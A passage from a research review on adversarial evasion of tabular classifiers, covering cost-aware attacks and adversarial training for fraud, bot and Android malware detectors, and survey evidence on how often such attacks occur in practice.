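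Each successful attack also brings a gain, such as the amount of a fraudulent payment. An attacker who wants a profit of at least τ will spend at most the gain minus τ, so the budget differs from row to row. If τ is $5, the attacker can spend up to $10 to get a $15 payment through, which is enough to change the device and email, and up to $495 for a $500 payment, which also covers a new card.

### Searching for cheap changes

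Their attack, Universal Greedy, needs the model's scores but no gradients. At each step it tries every affordable change to a single feature and picks the one with the highest value of

(rise in the score for the class the attacker wants) / (price of the change)

Suppose a new email domain improves the score by 0.05 and a new card improves it by 0.40. The improvement per dollar is 0.25 for the email domain and only 0.02 for the card, so the attack changes the email domain first. It keeps making changes until the prediction flips or the attacker can't afford any more.

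On IEEECIS, a table of about 600,000 card payments, the attack flipped more of TabNet's predictions than a version of PGD adapted to use prices did, and at lower cost. On average, it spent 3% more than the cheapest possible attack. Across all the models tested, it spent over 100 times the minimum on a few rows, as would happen if it bought a $20 card when a $0.10 device change was enough.

The attack succeeded on 45% of rows with a $10 budget and 57% with $30, averaged over logistic regression, XGBoost and TabNet. Budgets of $1, $3 and $10 all allow the same changes, because changing the device and email costs $0.30 in total and changing the card costs $20. The paper gives 68% for an unlimited budget, but this looks wrong because all three changes together cost $20.30, which a $30 budget already covers.

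Profit mattered much more on TwitterBot, a table of about 3,400 human and automated Twitter accounts. The attack succeeded on 87% of rows with no cost limit, but on only 22% when the attacker had to break even. Assuming an account's gain equals its number of followers, most of the evasions that succeeded without a limit would have lost money.

### Training under a cost limit

Universal Greedy needs thousands of model evaluations per row, which is too slow for training. Kireev and colleagues therefore train with PGD and use the projection step to bring each row back within the cost limit. They let categories take fractional values, so moving halfway to a $20 card costs $10.

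Raising the cost limit used in training is not always useful, because it may only add changes that no attacker can make, such as buying part of a card. Training with a $1 limit already covers device and email changes, which are the only changes an attacker with $10 can make. Raising the limit to $10 adds only partial card changes, and resisting these may reduce accuracy for no benefit.

The relaxation also allows almost unlimited changes to cheap categories. With a $10 budget, one column for the $0.10 device feature could rise by 100 while another fell by 100, although real values are 0 or 1. In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) fixed this by requiring the values for each categorical feature to be non-negative and sum to 1. They report that the earlier version performs significantly worse.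 Their method also protects tree ensembles by training a network to represent categories as robust vectors and giving those vectors to the trees.

A defender can also delete every feature that an attacker could change. The resulting model is immune to these attacks, so adversarial training is worthwhile only if it keeps more accuracy than deletion does.

| Table | What the attacker can change | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy without the changeable features |
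|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot | Account activity, such as likes and retweets | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| IEEECIS | Device, email domain, card type | 75.5% | 68.5% |
| HomeCredit (300,000 home-loan applicants) | 28 of 33 features | 68.0% | 55.6% |

On TwitterBot, deleting the features an attacker can change barely lowers accuracy, so Kireev and colleagues did not test adversarial training there. On HomeCredit, the same deletion leaves a model only slightly more accurate than chance, which is about 50%.

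The defended models were tested with Universal Greedy, an attack not used in training. Against attackers with a fixed budget, adversarial training worked on both IEEECIS and HomeCredit as long as the attacker spent no more than the defender had assumed. A defender who trained for a $10 budget and faced a $1,000 one still suffered large losses. On IEEECIS, training for a $30 budget reduced accuracy so much that deleting the three features the attacker could change was the better choice. This is unsurprising, since $30 is enough to change all three freely, and a model that resists every such change can make little use of them.

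Training with a single cost limit was less effective against attackers who seek profit. On HomeCredit, it gave little protection against them, and one setting even increased their profit. Training with a separate limit for each row, equal to the attacker's gain minus τ, worked better. Even with τ at $1 million, which protects only loans above that amount, it cut the attack success rate by 40% without reducing accuracy. The profits on HomeCredit are probably overstated, because the gain is counted as the whole loan, as if the borrower would repay none of it.

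Kireev and colleagues recommend profit-based training when the attacker's aim is unknown, because it also helped against attackers with fixed budgets. But it depends on the defender's estimates of prices and gains. When attackers in a test on IEEECIS could also raise the payment amount, profit-based training still helped, but stricter training no longer reliably gave more protection.

### Altering a transaction before the features are computed

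A fraud model usually combines the fields of the current payment with features computed from earlier payments, such as how many times a card was used in the past 24 hours. A fraudster cannot set that count directly. Changing it by paying at a different time or with another card would also change many other features.

*Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) describes a method developed at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, that attacks the raw fields during training and then updates the features that depend on them. If a card's payments in the past hour total $1,200, for example, reducing the current payment from $100 to $50 reduces the total to $1,150.

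Changing a payment's time is harder because it alters which earlier payments fall within each window. Recomputing all the features would be slow, so the researchers estimated them. For large groups, such as all the payments to a busy shop, they looked up the average value for the new hour. For small groups, such as the payments on one card, they trained a model to predict the new value. They discarded the features that these methods estimated badly, and the fraud model's performance did not drop significantly.

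After interviewing fraud experts, they gave each change a cost on a scale where all the changes together come to 100:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time of payment | up to 18 |
| Amount | up to 26 |
| New card number, other card details unchanged | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

The model was LightGBM, a tree ensemble, so the attacks used search instead of gradients. The best attack was a greedy search that tried values for every field and kept the single change that most reduced the fraud score. A random search with 500 tries per payment also did well, and beat a more elaborate method under most cost limits.

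The researchers started from an ordinary model and, in each round of adversarial training, attacked a sample of the fraudulent payments. The data covered about 34 million online payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent. Because fraud teams can investigate only a few alerts, the researchers measured performance by the area under the ROC curve up to a false alarm rate of 1%. The ordinary model scored 0.42 on this measure, which is scaled so that a perfect model scores 1.

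Adversarial training prevented a performance drop of about 30% under moderate attacks. Under the most aggressive attacks, the undefended model did no better than random guessing, while the defended models were much more robust. Without an attack, the defended models performed 4% to 7% worse than the undefended one. If that loss is relative, it is about 0.02 to 0.03 on the scale above.

Whether the defence is worthwhile depends on how much fraud comes from attackers who adapt in this way. Suppose it removes the entire 30% drop but always lowers performance by 4% to 7%. It would then break even when moderate attackers account for about 13% to 23% of fraud. Against attacks that destroy the model's performance entirely, a defence that lowers performance by 7% would break even when those attacks account for about 7% of fraud.

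The kinds of change included in training mattered more than the exact cost limit. Models trained with limits of 65 and 82 were similarly robust, because both limits allow the attacker to switch cards. A model trained with a limit of 30, which rules out new cards, did better against small attacks. All the tests used the same family of attacks as the training, so they don't show how robust the models are to kinds of change that Feedzai had not anticipated.

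### Can unrealistic training rows protect against realistic attacks?

PGD can produce a training row in milliseconds, while an attack that produces a working program may need most of a minute. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether training on the faster, unrealistic examples is enough to protect a model against realistic attacks. The answer was different in each of their three use cases.

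| Use and test attack | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris), FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic (Rbot), FENCE | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic (Virut), FENCE | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware, AIMED | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

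For the film reviews, the unrealistic examples contained misspelled words, while TextFooler replaces words with synonyms. Training on the misspelled examples gave partial protection against TextFooler, and training on four times as many did not improve it.

On botnet traffic, adversarial training with PGD gave complete protection against FENCE, the gradient attack that keeps linked features consistent. None of the rows PGD generated were valid, but both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. PGD was about eight times faster than FENCE, and training with it reduced ROC AUC less. On Virut, AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.788 with PGD training and to 0.719 with FENCE training.

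The perfect scores should be read with some caution. Dyrmishi and colleagues report 99.7% rather than 100% elsewhere in the paper, and they tested the defended botnet models only with gradient attacks. In earlier experiments on related botnet data, a genetic search found valid adversarial rows where a gradient attack found none. The Rbot model also had an AUC of only 0.635, so it may have reached perfect robust accuracy on botnet traffic partly by flagging most connections.

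For malware, PGD training barely improved robust accuracy. The realistic attack, AIMED, uses a genetic search to modify Windows programs and runs each modified program in an isolated environment to check that it still works. Training on 1,500 AIMED examples raised robust accuracy by 19 percentage points, while training on 1,500 PGD examples raised it by less than one. Using 6,000 PGD examples did not help either.

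Validity alone does not explain this failure, because when Dyrmishi and colleagues also trained on MOEVA rows that obeyed all the rules they had written for malware features, robust accuracy fell slightly, to 75.8%. A larger difference was how far the attacks moved the rows. On average, AIMED moved a program about 42 times the distance to the nearest harmless program, whereas PGD moved it only 2% of that distance. The two attacks also changed features in different directions. The malware model was a random forest, so the researchers had to build the PGD rows against a separate neural network, which may have made the rows even less useful.

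Before relying on easily generated rows, a defender can check whether they are likely to help by comparing them with a few realistic examples. The comparison covers which features the attack behind each set changes, in which direction and how far.

### Adversarial training on Android apps

DeepTrust, by Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues, won the feature-attack track of a 2025 competition for Android malware detectors. Each feature records whether an app contains a particular item, such as a permission or a web address. Ordinary PGD would produce fractional values for these features, so the researchers adapted adversarial training to add or remove whole items. At each step, their method changes the features with the largest gradients. If the total number of changes exceeds a limit, it undoes some at random.

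The competition tested detectors with two genetic searches that use the detector's score but no gradients. One search changed the features directly, and the other modified the apps themselves, using only changes that kept the app working. The table shows the share of malware each detector caught. The plain network and the two versions below it share one design and come from a separate experiment.

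| Detector | False alarms | No attack | 25 features changed | 100 features changed | App modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (linear model) | 0.4% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Sec-SVM (linear, evenly spread weights) | 0.4% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| XGBoost | 0.1% | 73.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | not tested |
| Plain network | 0.4% | 75.4% | 15.3% | 5.2% | not tested |
| Adversarially trained, up to 75 changes | 1.1% | 81.4% | 31.4% | 10.0% | not tested |
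| Adversarially trained, up to 100 changes | 1.6% | 84.2% | 37.7% | 9.6% | not tested |
| DeepTrust | 1.0% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 19.9% | 77.7% |

With 25 changes to each malicious app, adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate from 80% to 61% for one version of the network and 55% for the other. With 100 changes, the attack still succeeded on nearly 90% of the malicious apps that each version had caught before they were changed.

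Part of the gain may come from flagging more apps overall, because the adversarially trained versions raised about three to four times as many false alarms. Another network in the study, wAdvNet, used the same adversarial training settings as the first version but had a false alarm rate of only 0.4%. It caught just 17.0% of malware after 25 changes and 4.3% after 100, about the same as the plain network. wAdvNet has a different design, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that adversarial training could have little benefit at a fixed false alarm rate.

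DeepTrust adds a defence by combining two adversarially trained networks. If the first gives an app a high enough malware score, that score is final. Otherwise, the second network can classify the app, using an anomaly detector as well, and any app still undecided gets the first network's score. An attacker who has gradually lowered the first network's score may therefore suddenly face the second network.

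This design may protect apps partly by hiding the attacker's progress, which is close to gradient masking. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues credit its unpredictable decisions with frustrating step-by-step attacks. An attacker who knew about the design could attack both networks and the anomaly detector together, but the competition did not include such an attack. DeepTrust lost less than one percentage point on modified apps, which is impressive against an attacker who sees only the final score but is much weaker evidence of robustness against one who has the networks.

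### Evidence from systems in use

Fraudsters adapt to deployed models, but mostly in ways that need no gradients. They can try a different amount, card or location, see whether the payment goes through, and adjust. Melo and colleagues count blocked cards as part of the cost of this trial and error. A gradient-based attack would require the model's weights, or a substitute model similar enough that adversarial rows made to fool it also fool the deployed model. Both methods could produce the same payment, so a bank's records may not show which one a fraudster used.

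Survey evidence suggests that attackers rarely have the access that researchers assume. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and found that outsiders could usually either query a model and see its outputs or not reach it at all. It concludes that evasion is a relevant threat in practice, but that research on black-box attacks assumes an impractical number of queries. The thousands of evaluations in Universal Greedy and the 500 random tries in the Feedzai experiment would be hard to carry out against a live payment system that blocks suspicious cards.

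The same survey found that industry datasets often have fewer features than research datasets, which would make trial and error easier. Its participants came largely from social media, online AI communities and personal contacts, so they may not represent industry as a whole.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier survey of 139 practitioners, recorded some cases of evasion in practice. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (Grosse, 2024) summarises why some participants considered evasion irrelevant to their work: access to the data was controlled, evasion did not matter in their use case, or they had doubts about the attacker. The 2024 survey also reports that real attacks are currently less complex than those in academic papers.

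Public records of individual incidents are sparse. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (2024) combined earlier reports with new ones into a database of only 32 AI security incidents of all kinds. Many stemmed from a failure to follow ordinary security practice, and the reports often left out details needed to work out the attacker's motives. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, December 2024) stated that the reporting of such incidents still lacked practical standards.

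None of this evidence describes a confirmed case of someone using gradients to fool a deployed tabular model. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that this has never happened, since victims may not notice such an attack and have little reason to publish it. Melo and colleagues suggest that a company could adversarially train a model on data from before a known change in fraudsters' behaviour, then measure how well it performs on the fraud that followed. This test would not depend on knowing the attacker's method.
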